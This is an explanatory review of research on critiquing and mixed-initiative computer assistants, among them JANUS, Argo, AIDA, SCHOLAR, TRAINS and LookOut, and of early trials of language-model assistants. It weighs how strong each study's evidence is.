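A better way to avoid unwanted messages is to find out what the user is trying to do. JANUS had only one built-in goal, a kitchen that met common standards, so it often gave irrelevant advice. Its successor, HYDRA, had a questionnaire based on those professional designers give their clients. The answers determined which additional rules to apply.

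HYDRA's library contains an argument from safety for keeping the stove away from the door and an argument from efficiency against it. The program turns an argument into a rule when the designer enters its goal as important, so entering safety produces a rule that the stove should be away from the door, and entering efficiency produces the opposite rule. A designer who enters both can get contradictory messages, each with a number based on the importance the designer gave that goal.

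The contradiction is useful because the goals really conflict, and the designer has to choose between them. The questionnaire works less well for goals nobody has thought of. HYDRA can warn that a dishwasher is on the wrong side for a left-handed cook only if someone has entered that the cook is left-handed. HYDRA therefore also lets designers view the plan from a different perspective, such as resale value. In the paper's scenario, a designer puts the dishwasher on the left for the present owner, remembers that the family plans to sell in two years, and moves it back to the right.

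### What people did with the critics

Fischer and colleagues tested JANUS on people ranging from beginners to experts in both design and computer use. Participants improved a bad kitchen from the catalog, designed a good one to meet a set of constraints, and then filled in a questionnaire.

Some participants clearly learned new rules. Several students discovered that the building code requires at least one kitchen entrance to be 36 inches wide. One man learned to keep a stove away from a door, which he found especially relevant because small children were always running through his kitchen.

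Participants often ignored messages that appeared while they were working. One said she could attend to only one thing at a time and preferred to finish part of the design before asking for a critique. Others ignored messages because they already knew the rule or had seen the same message before. In the questionnaire, all the participants said the critics had helpfully reminded them of rules they had not been thinking about.

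Ignoring a message, like overriding a drug alert, does not necessarily mean missing a mistake. The chapter does not report how many ignored messages pointed to problems that remained in the finished kitchens.

The researchers call this evaluation informal. No comparison group designed the same kitchens without critics, and the chapter reports no scores for the resulting designs. Participants new to the system also had help from the experimenter during the first task. The test is good evidence that people could use JANUS and that the interruptions bothered some of them, but it cannot show that JANUS improved their designs.

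In a later paper, the group wrote that a study showed the 24 rules helped both amateurs and experts. The paper cites a 1989 publication on JANUS, so the study seems to be the same informal test, which can't support a claim as strong as "helped".

Professional designers also checked their plans in a way that JANUS could not, by imagining someone preparing an elaborate dinner or two people trying to cook at once. A plan can satisfy every rule about distances and still let the second cook block the oven. Fischer and colleagues concluded that the system needed a way to simulate a kitchen in use.

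### Argo and software design

Jason Robbins and colleagues at Irvine brought the approach into programming tools with Argo. Robbins contrasts its critics with a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the machine. A compiler rejects illegal programs but accepts bad ones, and it runs only after someone has written the code. Mistakes in the overall design are much cheaper to fix before then, with typical estimates putting the cost during testing at more than ten times the cost during high-level design.

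In one version, Argo/UML, a designer draws a diagram of classes, which are the kinds of object a program will handle, such as students and courses. When the designer adds a class, critics flag its missing name, variables and operations, and each comment disappears as the designer fills in the missing part. In one example, a class for graduate students inherits features from two other classes. Java does not allow this, so a critic explains how to achieve a similar result with a feature Java does have.

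Argo puts small marks on the diagram and adds its comments to a "to do" list, which the designer can read at any time. This is a compromise between active and passive critics, because the program checks for problems continuously without interrupting the designer. A designer who never opens the list could still finish a bad design, as people did with FRAMER's passive critics.

Robbins illustrates the other controls with a designer who is building a web-page editor and has chosen a spelling checker called SpellQuick. A critic detects that two other checkers in the library could take its place. It compares the names and formats of the messages that each component exchanges with the rest of the program, but not their meaning, so the designer has to judge whether the substitutes would really work. The designer can respond in several ways:

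| Response | Result |
|---|---|
| Dismiss | The comment does not return, and Argo asks for a reason and stores it |
| Hush | The critic and its comments disappear for several minutes |
| Mark the choice of components as "not now" | Argo turns off all critics of this type |
| Fix It | A series of dialog boxes guides the designer through the replacement |

This scenario is hypothetical, and Robbins notes that the version of Argo in it did not yet have all these features.

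The stored reasons are the kind of information HyperCritic lacked. Argo prompts the designer for a reason only when the designer rejects a comment, and designers may be fairly willing to give one then. Robbins cites an evaluation of another critiquing system in which experienced designers often explained their decisions when they disagreed with the criticism.

### Many demonstrations, few measurements

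Robbins's 1998 survey of critiquing systems compares what the systems could do, not how well people worked with them. He subjectively scored critics, tutoring programs and other kinds of assistant on how well they support each step of improving a design, and he assumed that the knowledge in the systems was mostly correct and useful. Irandoust later observed that researchers generally defined critiquing by its expected or observed benefits, such as deeper reflection and learning, and such definitions make it easy to take those benefits for granted.

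Fischer and colleagues at Colorado explained why they worked informally when they described their method for recording arguments. They preferred intensive use by a few people at a time because they had found it especially informative for building systems. This is a sensible way to improve a prototype. A few sessions were enough to learn that people ignored messages while drawing, and a large trial of JANUS would have measured a program the group already planned to replace. The group also expected to learn more about its systems' strengths and weaknesses once people used them in realistic work.

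Their view of design also suggests that an experimenter cannot score a kitchen against a correct answer. But one group could still have designed kitchens with the critics on and another with them off, and the experimenter could have counted the building code violations in each group's plans. That count alone would favor JANUS, because the program checks some of the same rules, so professional designers could also have rated the plans without knowing which group had produced them.

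## Controlled tests of critiquing

Philip Smith and his colleagues at Ohio State University, who had also worked on the flight planner, tested critiquing with comparison groups, which the JANUS studies lacked. They chose a laboratory task with a correct answer so they could count how many people got it wrong.

The task is antibody identification. Before a transfusion, a medical technologist in a hospital blood bank checks whether the patient's blood contains antibodies that would attack the donor's red cells. In *Computers to aid blood typing*, Smith mentions more than 400 antibodies a patient may have besides those of the main blood groups. Fewer than one person in ten has an unusual antibody, but if the technologist misses it, the patient may receive blood that triggers a rejection response.

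### How a technologist rules out antibodies

Red cells carry molecules called antigens on their surface, and each antibody binds to a particular antigen, as anti-K binds to K. The technologist mixes the patient's serum, the liquid that contains the antibodies, with a panel of test cells whose antigens are listed. If a cell sample clumps, the serum contains an antibody to something on those cells. If the sample does not clump, the technologist can normally rule out antibodies to every antigen the cells carry.

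A real panel has many more cells and antigens than this invented one, which covers only the antigens C, E, K and S.

| Test cell | Antigens on it | Reaction | Antibodies ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C and S | None | Anti-C and anti-S |
| 2 | E | Clumps | None |
| 3 | E and K | Clumps | None |

Cell 2 carries only E, so the patient must have anti-E. Anti-E also explains the reaction of cell 3, so the technologist may be tempted to stop there. But cell 3 is the only one that carries K, and anti-E would have made it clump whether or not the patient also has anti-K, a problem technologists call masking. They need a fourth cell that carries K but not E. If it clumps, the patient has both antibodies, and a technologist who had stopped at anti-E could have approved blood that carried K.

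In *Design concepts underlying the use of an expert system*, Smith, Heinz Obradovich and colleagues list noisy data, along with masking, among the difficulties of the task. A weak antibody, for instance, may fail to clump a cell that carries its antigen. If this patient had a weak anti-S, cell 1 might show no reaction, and the usual rule would wrongly exclude anti-S.

Strohm, Smith and colleagues (1991) analyzed errors in such work and suggested computer aids to detect mistaken rule-outs and missing test results. They also suggested careful review before transfusion and a better layout for the panels, neither of which requires an expert system.

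### When the computer did part of the work

Guerlain, Smith and colleagues first compared two roles for the computer in a pilot study with 32 certified technologists, described in *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (1996). In one version, the computer completed parts of the analysis whenever the technologist asked it to. In the other, the technologist did the whole analysis and the computer criticized it along the way.

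Technologists made 29 percent more errors with the version that did part of the work than with the critiquing version. It is unclear whether this is a relative increase or an increase of 29 percentage points. If technologists made errors on 20 of every 100 cases with the critiquing version, a relative increase would bring the number to about 26, and an increase in percentage points would bring it to 49.

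The weak anti-S shows one way that handing over part of the work could lead to an error. If the technologist asks the computer to do the ruling out, it crosses off anti-S because cell 1 did not clump, and she continues with the shorter list. To correct the error, she would have to go back and check a step she did not do herself.

With the critiquing version, she examines cell 1 herself. If she suspects a weak antibody, she leaves anti-S on the list, and the program objects that she should have ruled it out. The program's rule is still wrong, but she has already thought about the decision it objects to, so she has grounds for rejecting the objection. A technologist who did not suspect a weak antibody would rule out anti-S and receive no comment. The critiquing version therefore lets a technologist use her own knowledge but does not add to it.

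These technologists had asked for the computer's help, unlike the pilots whose flight planner displayed a route as soon as the case began. Letting people choose when to use automation does not seem enough to prevent extra errors.

The pilot study was small, but it tests Woods's argument more directly than most of the evidence on critiquing, because people in both conditions had a program to help them and the conditions differed in whether the person or the program did the work.

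### The test of AIDA

The group then built a full critiquing system, the Antibody Identification Assistant, or AIDA. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) gave an early report of its evaluation in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, and a longer account followed in *Human Factors* in 1999.

AIDA monitored four kinds of error, which the invented panel can illustrate:

- The technologist rules out an antibody without good evidence, such as anti-K on the basis of cell 3, which clumped.
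- She fails to rule out an antibody that the evidence excludes, such as anti-C after cell 1 showed no reaction.
- She leaves out a step of the protocol, for example by finishing without a cell that carries K but not E.
- She gives an answer that does not fit the data. Anti-K alone, for example, cannot explain why cell 2 clumped.

One group of medical technologists solved four cases with the critiquing system AIDA, and a control group solved the same cases with no decision support. The AIDA group made no misdiagnoses in three of the four cases, and its misdiagnosis rate across all four was significantly lower than the control group's (*p* < 0.000005).

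The AIDA study provides much stronger evidence that critiquing can prevent errors than any available for HyperCritic, whose comments never reached the treating doctors during its test. The participants in the AIDA study did this work professionally, and the experimenters scored their final diagnoses instead of asking whether they liked the advice.

Errors can still occur on cases where a study counted none. If 15 technologists all get a case right, for example, the true error rate could still be as high as about 18% at the usual 95% confidence level. A hospital that adopted AIDA should expect some misdiagnoses even on cases that suited the program.

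The three cases also cannot show that critiquing is better than recommending an answer. AIDA's knowledge was adequate for them, and in this task checking an analysis takes nearly the same knowledge as doing it. A program that can determine which antibodies each cell excludes, and which further cells are necessary, has most of what it needs to name the antibody. A version of AIDA that only printed its answer might therefore have eliminated misdiagnoses on the same three cases, as long as the technologists accepted it. No such version of JANUS was possible, because it could not have designed a kitchen itself.

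Critiquing and recommending should differ most when the program is wrong. Irandoust presents critics as, in principle, an answer to the "brittle case problem", and one case in the AIDA experiment tested this.

### The case beyond the program's knowledge

In that case, the computer's knowledge was not fully competent. Guerlain and colleagues report "a trend for improved performance" among the technologists who used AIDA, which they contrast with people's usual failure to recover from a brittle program's faulty reasoning. The very small *p*-value is for all four cases combined and could come mostly from the three on which AIDA's users made no errors, so it does not support a claim about this case alone.

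A trend in a small experiment can be consistent with either a large benefit or none. In a hypothetical experiment, 8 of 15 people misdiagnose a case without help and 4 of 15 misdiagnose it with a program's help. The program seems to have halved the error rate, but if it had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would still appear in about one experiment in four. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall in the error rate from 50% to 25%, an experimenter would need nearly 60 people in each group.

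The trend on this case favored AIDA, which is some reassurance that the program did not make people much worse. But a trend from a single case is weak evidence that critiquing improves performance when the program's knowledge falls short.

An incompletely competent program can also give good advice on the parts of a case it can handle. If the patient has a weak anti-S as well as anti-E, the program would be wrong about anti-S but right to require a cell with K and no E. A technologist could benefit from the advice about the cell even if she missed the mistake about anti-S, so better performance on such a case would not by itself show that people had detected the program's errors.

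A more informative experiment would have a control group, a group that received AIDA's answers and a group that received its critiques, all working on several cases that AIDA would get wrong. The pilot study had something like the answer and critique groups, and the AIDA evaluation had the control and critique groups. Comparing the two studies' results would be risky because the programs and cases may have differed.

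### A task with a protocol to check

AIDA could check for missing steps because laboratories have a standard way to rule out antibodies. Physicians disagree more about how to anesthetize a patient with kidney failure, and kitchen design has no standard order. A critiquing system in those fields can still find definite mistakes, but it has less basis for identifying skipped steps. The blood bank results should therefore apply most readily to other work with an accepted procedure and a right answer.

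A task with a clear procedure is also easier to teach, so a hospital might ask whether training would work as well as a critic. Obradovich, Smith and colleagues tested a tutoring system for antibody identification with 15 students whose instructor used it in teaching. None solved the case given before the teaching, but 87% of their answers on later cases were correct. A control group of 15 used the system with its tutoring functions turned off and improved by only 20%. The instructor contributed to the larger gain, but students could clearly learn much of this skill.

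Training is unlikely to replace a critic completely. The control group in the AIDA evaluation consisted of trained technologists, and they still made mistakes. Strohm and colleagues attributed 16 of the errors they analyzed to clerical mistakes and slips such as memory lapses. People make such errors even when they know the procedure, and a program that checks every step can catch them.

### Criticism before and after an error

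AIDA's users got feedback while they were still working on a case. Barry Silverman, at George Washington University, studied whether the timing of criticism matters, using tasks in which competent people tend to repeat the same mistake, which he called a bias. *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems* (Silverman and Wenig, 1993) gives the example of a gambler who is too confident about the next color on a roulette wheel because the last ten spins came up black.

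A critic can warn the gambler before he bets that earlier spins do not affect the next one, or correct him afterward. The warning is an influencer, like the red areas on a kitchen plan, and Silverman called the correction a debiaser. *Building a better critic* (Silverman, 1992) describes influencers as positive criticism because they come before or during the task and do not imply that anyone has made a mistake.

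Silverman also surveyed critiquing systems in 1992, and Hagglund's *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (1993) refers readers to that survey. Also in 1992, Silverman and Mezher complained in *Expert Critics in Engineering Design* that existing critics waited until the user had finished and then gave all their criticism at once. The prevailing theory recommended this approach, but they considered it too limited and found that it often frustrated users.

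Silverman and Wenig bring together evidence from four tasks:

| Task | Participants | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability problems | 145, with intermediate to expert skill in statistics | Influencers worked better than debiasers at every skill level |
| Discovering a rule about numbers | 70 | Criticism before and during the task worked far better than criticism afterward |
| Writing Army decision papers | 27 experts and 93 students | Influencers helped, and experts needed fewer of them |
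| Placing antennas on a ship | 4 supervisors of designers | Supervisors preferred influencers after trying a critic that had only debiasers |

The number task was a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. In its usual form, the experimenter says that 2-4-6 fits a secret rule, and the player proposes other sets of three numbers and learns whether each one fits. Many players guess that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" and test sets such as 8-10-12. These all fit, so the players become more confident, but the rule may be "any increasing numbers". A set such as 1-2-3 would expose the mistake, because it fits the rule but not the players' guess.

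An influencer could advise the player to try sets that his guess rules out. Participants who received such criticism before and during the task did far better than those who received only debiasing afterward. Silverman and Wenig found no evidence that criticism after the task helped anyone, and they report in their summary of the results that participants ignored it.

The disadvantage of late criticism comes partly from this puzzle. Players have to gather evidence within a time limit, so advice on how to gather it is of little use once they have finished. In medicine, ATTENDING also waited for a complete plan, but the anesthesiologist could still change that plan before giving the patient any drugs. Late criticism is a bigger problem when the user has to redo a lot of work, as Fischer's group found with FRAMER.

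In the probability experiments, however, debiasers became more useful as the problems became harder, because the influencers failed to hold people's attention. People struggling with a hard problem may not see why a general warning is relevant until they have made the mistake it describes. Even so, debiasing alone was almost always unsuitable.

The evidence for these conclusions is hard to judge. Graduate students in Silverman's program built the critics for the probability and number tasks and ran the experiments as class projects. Each of the six teams working on probability had its own theory of the errors and its own critic, so a critic with influencers might have done better because of its content rather than its influencers. Silverman and Wenig adjusted for participants' skill when comparing the teams, and they acknowledge that the wording and presentation of the criticism seemed to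 have a significant effect. Their summary gives no error rates or other measure of how large the differences were. The ship-antenna result rests on the reactions of four people. The experiments support giving some help early, but a designer could not use them to predict how many errors that help would prevent.

Silverman and Wenig also distinguish between knowledge a person has but neglects and knowledge the person lacks. A technologist who understands masking but forgets to check for anti-K needs only a reminder. That reminder might confuse someone who has never heard of masking and needs an explanation. A critic that cannot distinguish between these users will either explain too much to the expert or give the beginner too little help. In the version of the Army program they describe, every user who triggered a lesson saw the same sequence of explanations.

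### Early help that supplies an answer

An influencer can be advice about method, such as a suggestion to look for evidence against a guess. It can also be an example or a ready-made answer, which resembles the suggestions that led pilots toward a poor route. Users of the Army critic had to list criteria for judging new equipment, and the critic was designed to offer them standard criteria to copy and edit. Silverman and Wenig write that people find editing easier than writing from scratch, and that what they copy acts as an anchor that affects the final result.

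The designers wanted the examples to serve as good anchors, because writers tended to concentrate on technical details and neglect how soldiers would use the equipment in the field. Well-chosen examples could correct this imbalance, but an unsuitable one would presumably influence writers in the same way. None of the reported experiments tested how people responded to bad defaults, so influencers may have an advantage only when the help is sound.

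In a sample session that Silverman and Wenig based on altered data, a writer corrects the critic. She has listed two criteria for a satellite communications system, one for messages received and one for messages sent "in a dirty battlefield". The critic flags these as too specific for senior decision makers and suggests replacing both with "Communications successfully completed". She can accept, edit or reject the suggestion. She accepts the broader wording but adds the battlefield back, because the critic's version had dropped the conditions in which the equipment would have to work.

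## Cooperative and mixed-initiative systems of the 1990s

A critiquing system needs a plan to comment on, and it is usually built for a problem that is already defined. Some researchers wanted programs that would also help people define the problem. They drew on two ideas that are easy to confuse.

In cooperative problem solving, a person and a computer both help define and solve the problem. In a mixed-initiative system, either of them can take the lead, for example by asking a question, changing the subject or proposing the next step. A system can have one of these features without the other, because sharing the work doesn't require sharing control of the conversation, or vice versa.

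| | One party leads | Either party can lead |
|---|---|---|
| Both work on the solution | LISP-CRITIC | TRAINS-95 |
| The program supplies the solution | MYCIN | SCHOLAR |

*Beyond Intelligent Interfaces* (Fischer and Reeves, 1992) describes LISP-CRITIC, which suggested improvements to Lisp programs. A programmer selected some code and asked for help making it easier to read or faster to run. The programmer and LISP-CRITIC both contributed to the finished code, but the programmer always led. In SCHOLAR, a geography tutor, the student and the program could both ask questions, but they had no problem to solve together because the program already held the answers. TRAINS-95, a program for planning train routes, combined cooperation with mixed initiative.

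### Conversations in a hardware store

Gerhard Fischer and Brent Reeves thought that their own group's early systems fell short of real cooperation. They looked for a place where people already cooperated well and chose McGuckin Hardware in Boulder, Colorado, which stocked more than 350,000 different items. Like users of a large computer system, its customers might not know that a tool existed, where to find it, when to use it or how to combine it with another.

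With the store's permission, Fischer and Reeves observed customers and sales staff and audiotaped their conversations. They transcribed and closely analyzed some of the recordings. Video would have captured more, but filming would have disrupted the store.

In one conversation, a customer asked for a couple of heaters for a downstairs hallway. The salesperson asked how high the ceiling was, and they settled on two heaters. The customer then mentioned that the hallway got so cold because of the stairs at its end. The salesperson asked where the stairs led and learned that they went up to a landing with a cathedral ceiling. The problem was now how to keep heat in rather than how to add it, and he suggested putting a door across the stairs or a ceiling fan above to blow the warm air back down.

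A consultation program with no question about stairs would have missed them, as the pump program missed the rag. Even asking the customer to describe the problem at the start might not have helped, because the customer mentioned the stairs only after the two had agreed on a solution. Fischer and Reeves concluded that people often cannot state a problem fully until they have begun to solve it.

Another customer wanted a small fastener to attach the bottom of a sign to a square metal pole. The salesperson first suggested one that needed a bigger hole than the pole had, but the customer had no way to drill a larger hole. The customer pointed to a different fastener, but it was meant for hollow doors. A third might have given way in a strong wind. The salesperson then brought out a self-tapping bolt, which cuts its own thread, and the customer asked whether it could be removed. As they talked,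 the customer learned about fasteners and the salesperson learned about the pole.

Fischer and Reeves drew several lessons for design:

- People rarely spoke in complete sentences and often misunderstood each other, but they almost always recovered by talking it over. A program therefore needs ways to repair misunderstandings more than it needs to parse complicated sentences.
- Customers described what they wanted in many ways. Some brought in a broken part, some pointed at an item, and one asked for a lock that would qualify for cheaper insurance. A program should accept more than one kind of description.
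- The store preferred to hire people who had worked in a trade such as plumbing over people who had sold plumbing supplies. Similarly, a good set of tools is not enough without knowledge of how they perform in use, which JANUS's critics were meant to supply for kitchens.

The recordings are good evidence that a problem can change during a conversation, since one clear case is enough to show that. They are weaker evidence about what makes advice succeed. Fischer and Reeves picked the store for its reputation and profits and did not record a less successful store for comparison, where customers may talk in much the same way. They also don't report how often customers redefined their problems, or whether the advice made the hallway warmer.

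The lessons are also hard to put into a program. SYSTEMS' ASSISTANT, an earlier system from Fischer's group, let users volunteer information instead of waiting for questions. Its builders found that this required more elaborate knowledge in the program as well as a different interface. For example, a program can use a remark about stairs only if it represents how stairs affect warm air.

### SCHOLAR and the student's questions

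Mixed initiative began in teaching. Earlier teaching programs stored "frames" of text, questions and expected answers that a teacher had entered in advance. In 1970 Jaime Carbonell proposed storing a network of facts instead, which a program could use to generate its own questions and answer the student's. If the network records that Santiago is the capital of Chile, for example, the program can ask for the capital, check the student's reply, or answer a student who asks.

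SCHOLAR, which taught the geography of South America, was built on this idea. *Comparison of Two Teaching Strategies in Computer-Assisted Instruction* (Collins, 1974) reproduces a transcript in which the program asks a high-school student for the capital of Chile. The student instead asks for some cities in Chile. SCHOLAR lists eight, starting with Santiago, and adds that the student can now answer or ask something else. The student answers "Santiago", and SCHOLAR congratulates the student.

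Allan Collins ran three experiments with eight students each. Every student learned about two countries from a version of SCHOLAR that imitated human tutors and about two others from a version that presented a block of facts and then asked about them. In the first two experiments, students could interrupt the tutoring version with questions, and they learned significantly more from it. Collins made the two versions more alike for the third experiment, and the difference was no longer significant. He concluded that most of the advantage came from going over the material a second time in greater depth, as human tutors did, and that letting students ask questions added only a little.

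Collins was one of the few researchers who tried to isolate the effect of initiative, and his result was discouraging. However, his groups of eight were too small to rule out a modest benefit. The students also knew nothing about Chile that the program needed to learn, whereas only the customer in the hardware store knew about the stairs. Taking the lead probably helps people more when they have information to contribute.

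### Planning train routes together

At the University of Rochester, James Allen, George Ferguson and their colleagues applied mixed initiative to planning. According to *The TRAINS project*, an account of the group's first years, they produced a new demonstration system each year, built around one dialogue that illustrated aspects of their research. Such a demonstration shows that the parts of a system can work together on the chosen conversation, but gives little idea of how the system will respond when someone new to it says something else.

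Ferguson, Allen and Miller (1996) describe TRAINS-95, a system meant for people unfamiliar with it. The user, called the manager, had to send trains to certain cities on a map of the eastern United States and Canada. The manager could speak, type or click, and the system answered aloud and drew routes on the map.

In one real session, the manager needs trains in Detroit, Syracuse and Montreal, and begins by sending the Chicago train to Detroit. The system draws a route through Toledo and reports, without being asked, that bad weather there will add five hours. The manager accepts the delay and turns to sending the Atlanta train to Syracuse.

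The system cannot plan a route that long, so it takes the lead and asks the manager for one. The manager suggests going through Charleston and Pittsburgh. The system draws this route, which also passes through Cincinnati, and reports that construction is delaying traffic there. This time the manager objects to the delay and asks for Charleston and Buffalo instead. The system redraws the route, and the manager finishes by sending the Philadelphia train to Montreal.

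The system draws a complete route as soon as it can, and the manager accepts or corrects it. The manager never explains why a delay is acceptable in Toledo but not in Cincinnati, and the system can plan without that information. Ferguson and colleagues call this strategy "look then leap" and compare it to a committee that starts from a rough proposal because people find it easier to criticize something definite.

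This reverses the roles in a critiquing system, and it calls for caution because some pilots accepted a poor route from the flight planner. TRAINS-95 partly guarded against this problem by pointing out the drawbacks of its own routes, but it could point out only delays that were in its data. The pilots' trouble came from a danger that their program could not represent.

The session also needed a human partner partly because the designers had limited the program's route finder. Ferguson and colleagues acknowledge that they could easily have built a perfect one for this map. Instead, they deliberately restricted it to routes of fewer than four hops between cities and had it choose at random among the possibilities, so that the manager would have to step in. The session therefore shows that a person and a program can plan together, but not that this task required them to.

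Their case that realistic tasks do require it rests partly on an hour of recorded conversation between people solving problems together. Of what the people said, 23% suggested a course of action, 25% evaluated or compared options, 13% established the state of the world, and 13% clarified or confirmed what someone had said. The analysis was informal and covered only one hour, but it suggests that even a perfect route finder would take over only part of the work, because planners spend much of their time deciding what they want and finding out what is going on.

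### How well people could use TRAINS

Sixteen computer science undergraduates who had never used TRAINS-95, a planning program, tried it after watching a two-minute video. They completed the task in 73 of 80 sessions. On average, they took 68% as long when speaking as when typing, even though the system recognized only about 75% of their words.

All seven failures occurred when users were speaking to the system. In three of them, the user misread what the system had done and stopped, thinking the trains were where they should be. In the other four, the system proposed an inefficient route and misrecognized the user's rejection as acceptance. It then treated the user's corrections as extensions of the route, so the route ran past its destination. The hardware store's staff had repaired nearly all their misunderstandings, but here some went undetected.

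The experiment compared speech with typing. It did not test a version in which only the manager or only the system could lead, or have people plan the routes alone with a map and a list of delays. The 73 successes are good evidence that people could use the system, but they don't show whether mixed initiative helped.

Stent and Allen (1997), in *TRAINS-96 System Evaluation*, tested the next version, which added distances and travel times and was supposed to make routes easier to change. Sixteen new users worked on the same five problems. Stent and Allen treated each person's first session as practice, which left 64 sessions.

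| Outcome | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Goals met | 42 |
| Goals met at some point, then undone while changing a route | 7 |
| Goals never met | 6 |
| Goals not met, but the user thought they were | 4 |
| System crashed | 5 |

Users had the most trouble changing routes. One user had every train in place after two minutes and then spent about seven more trying to improve one route. Others asked for the same change in five or six different ways, and the system still didn't make it. A programming error caused some of this trouble. The manager could formally take the lead at any time, but this helped little when the system could not carry out the request.

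A sixth problem, which Stent and Allen excluded from their main results, revealed another limit. Users had to send as many trains as possible to Scranton, with no route longer than 25 hours and no piece of track used twice. The sensible approach was to ask the system how long each route would take, but very few users did. Only two met all the conditions, and Stent and Allen attributed their success to luck. Some users had decided that the system couldn't answer questions because it hadn't understood the ones they asked in earlier sessions. A designer who wants users to take the lead therefore has to make sure that their first attempts work.

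Stent and Allen also tested an addition that pieced together garbled sentences and a display that showed users which words the system had heard. Neither made a statistically significant difference. The researchers thought an experiment of this kind would need at least 100 people.

### Whether a program should act unasked

Researchers disagreed more sharply about programs that act while the user is busy with something else than about systems like TRAINS, which a manager sat down to talk to. In 1997 Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland published a debate on the subject. Maes represented researchers building software agents, which monitor what a user is doing and carry out tasks automatically. Shneiderman favored direct manipulation, in which people act on visible objects on the screen and see the result immediately.

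Suppose a woman gets an email suggesting lunch on Thursday. With direct manipulation, she might drag the message onto Thursday in her calendar, which takes a little effort, but she knows what will happen. An agent would read the message and make the appointment for her. This saves her the effort if the agent guesses right, but she has to undo its work if it guesses wrong.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research argued for combining automation with direct control by the user. He warned against using complex reasoning to make up for a badly designed interface, but also against giving up automation that could save a lot of work. He proposed a rule for deciding when an agent should act, based on how likely it is to be right and how serious a wrong guess would be.

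The rule compares four outcomes, because the user either wants the service or does not, and the program either acts or does not. Let *B* be the gain from acting when the user wants it, compared with doing nothing. Let *C* be the loss from acting when the user does not want it, again compared with doing nothing. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the service, then acting changes the user's position on average by

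*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

This is positive when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *B*), so the program should act above that threshold and wait below it. If *C* is 0.6 and *B* is 0.4, the threshold is 0.6. On average, acting gains 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10 at a probability of 0.7 and loses 0.10 at 0.5.

The threshold depends on the circumstances. If the user is concentrating on something else, an interruption is more disruptive, and raising *C* to 0.9 raises the threshold to about 0.69. If the user is in a hurry, wanted help is more valuable, and raising *B* to 0.9 with *C* still at 0.6 lowers the threshold to 0.4.

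The program can also display a question about whether the user wants the service. A question usually annoys people less than an unwanted action, but it helps less than doing what they want. Suppose the question has a utility of −0.1 when the user doesn't want the service and 0.3 when the user does, with *C* and *B* at their original values.

| Probability that the user wants the service | Average result of acting | Average result of asking | Best choice |
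|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.02 | Do nothing |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | 0.10 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.26 | Act |

With these numbers, the program should ask when the probability is between 0.25 and about 0.83, and act only above that.

### LookOut

Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, an addition to Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from its text how likely the user was to want the calendar. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or acted without asking.

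If it went ahead, LookOut searched the message for a date and time and filled in an appointment for the user to correct or save. If it found only a vague reference such as "next week", it displayed that week of the calendar and left the rest to the user. Horvitz thought it better for a program to do less and get it right than to do more and make the user undo it. Users could also call up LookOut by clicking an icon, or change the thresholds. In one mode an animated character asked the questions aloud, and if the user didn't reply, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

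Horvitz also tried to time the offers well. He recorded how long several users spent on a message before they opened the calendar themselves. They spent longer on longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those messages.

That timing study is the only user data Horvitz reports. LookOut shows that a working program can apply the rule, but Horvitz did not compare people's work with and without LookOut, or test the threshold against a simpler policy such as always asking. Mutlu, in slides for a university design course, calls Horvitz's paper the foundational framework for programs that act without being asked, a standing the paper owes to its reasoning rather than to a trial.

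The rule follows from the definitions of *p*, *B* and *C*, so it needs no experiment. But a designer has to estimate all three, and *p* is easy to get wrong. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of the messages about meetings and 10% of the others. If half the messages in a test set are about meetings, 90% of the flagged messages will be about meetings. In an inbox where only 5% of messages are about meetings, that figure falls to about 32%. A program that still used the 90% figure would interrupt far too often. LookOut kept learning from each user's email, which could correct such an error over time, but Horvitz gives no figures on how well it did.

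The rule also depends on whether the user wants help, which is different from whether the help is good. A pilot with a thunderstorm ahead wants a new route, so a designer who set *B* on the assumption that every route was sound would have the flight planner display one immediately. The designer should also allow for the chance that the route was poor and the pilot would accept it anyway. Horvitz could safely ignore this risk in LookOut because users could see a wrong appointment on the screen and correct it before saving.

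## Trials of language-model assistants compared with the older findings

TRAINS-95 could plan train routes on one small map. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from an enormous amount of text and can discuss almost any subject in ordinary language, with either party taking the lead. Researchers have begun running randomized trials of these models as assistants, mostly in medicine. These trials can test four predictions that follow from the older work.

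| Prediction | Result so far | Models behind the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A person with a machine can do worse than the machine alone | Supported | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, Llama 4 Scout |
| Advice shown early narrows the user's judgment | Untested for wrong advice; early advice did no detectable harm when it was mostly sound | GPT-4 |
| Errors outside the system's competence pass unnoticed | Partly supported | GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout, ChatGPT-5.1 |
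| Criticizing the user's own answer does less harm than recommending one | Untested | GPT-4o, compared only with no assistance |

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and ChatGPT-5.1 from late 2025. All of these models are older than the best ones available in autumn 2026, so the trials are better evidence of how people use advice than of how good the advice now is.

### Pairs that scored below their model

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some with only conventional resources. Access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to their scores. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources, so the physicians with access would have scored higher if they had submitted its answers.

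In the same year, Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments with many kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. Pairs tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger of the two, and better than the person alone when the person was stronger.

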